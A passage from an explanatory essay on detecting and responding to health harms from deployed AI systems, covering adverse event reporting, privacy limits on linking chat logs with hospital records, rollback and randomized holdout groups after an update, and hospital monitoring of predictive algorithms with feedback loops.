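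Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend requiring companies to report a narrow class of severe events and keeping reports of lesser harms voluntary. They worry that broader duties would swamp the system with poor reports. For health research, the report form should record at least the product, the dates of use and the date symptoms began. Analysts could use those dates to select cases for closer study, but reports alone would still be too selective for a self-controlled case series.

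### Who holds the data

Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) notes that private companies hold most of the information about how deployed AI systems perform. A study of personal use has to link these companies' records of who used which model and when to hospitals' records of who fell ill.

Privacy rules limit what researchers can do with the medical half of the data. In the United States, the privacy law HIPAA lets hospitals release anonymised records, but the standard method removes every date except the year, which makes the records useless for a case-crossover study. Hospitals can instead share a "limited data set", which keeps admission dates and ZIP codes, without each patient's permission if the researchers sign an agreement on how they will use it. Hospitals may also give identifiable records to public health authorities. In Denmark, the researchers could search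 psychiatric notes without consent, but the law doesn't allow them to share the data.

None of this gives researchers a right to an AI company's logs. The most practical option may be to ask patients to download their own ChatGPT history and agree to have it linked to their medical records. Patients who agree may not be typical, and those who are paranoid about surveillance are especially likely to refuse.

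### Acting on a signal alone

An AI company doesn't need proof before it acts on a signal. Suppose an update is still in service and the screen finds a ratio of 1.30 for an illness with 100 admissions a day. If only one such signal in five is real, leaving the update in place would cause an average of six extra admissions a day. Restoring the old version is often easy, and in April 2025 it took OpenAI about a day. Before switching back, the company should check that the old version doesn't have a worse fault.

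If the update is no longer in use, the company can search its logs for the cause and test future models for the same fault. Unlike outside researchers, it can also keep a random group of users on the old version when it releases a new one. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 10 million people in each group, about 7,000 per group would show these signs in a week, enough to detect an increase of about 5 percent. Signs in a conversation aren't the same as illness, but random assignment would remove the problems with holidays, trends and news coverage, as long as the company measured the signs the same way for both models.

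A hospital that sees a signal after switching on its own algorithm can have its quality team investigate. In *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026) suggest that hospitals track harm for each version of a tool, then recalibrate it, retrain it or go back to an earlier version if necessary. Loaiza-Bonilla has a financial stake in the field, but the advice seems sensible.

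The team has to judge the tool carefully, because doctors act on its predictions and can make correct ones look wrong. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, discuss an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month. Suppose it correctly gives 100 patients a 30 percent risk, and doctors halve that risk by seeing them early. Only 15 return, so the algorithm appears to have overestimated the risk. If the hospital then lowered its risk estimates, these patients might lose the early appointments that were protecting them.

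A health agency could ask the company for exact rollout dates and usage figures, and ask emergency departments to question every patient with the flagged illness about recent AI use. Gailmard and colleagues note that several US agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, already have recall and enforcement powers that can apply to unsafe AI products. But a single unconfirmed signal is too weak to justify a recall, and a public warning would also harm the research by changing who goes to hospital and what doctors write down. Unless people seem to be in immediate danger, the agency should start collecting the extra data before it announces anything.
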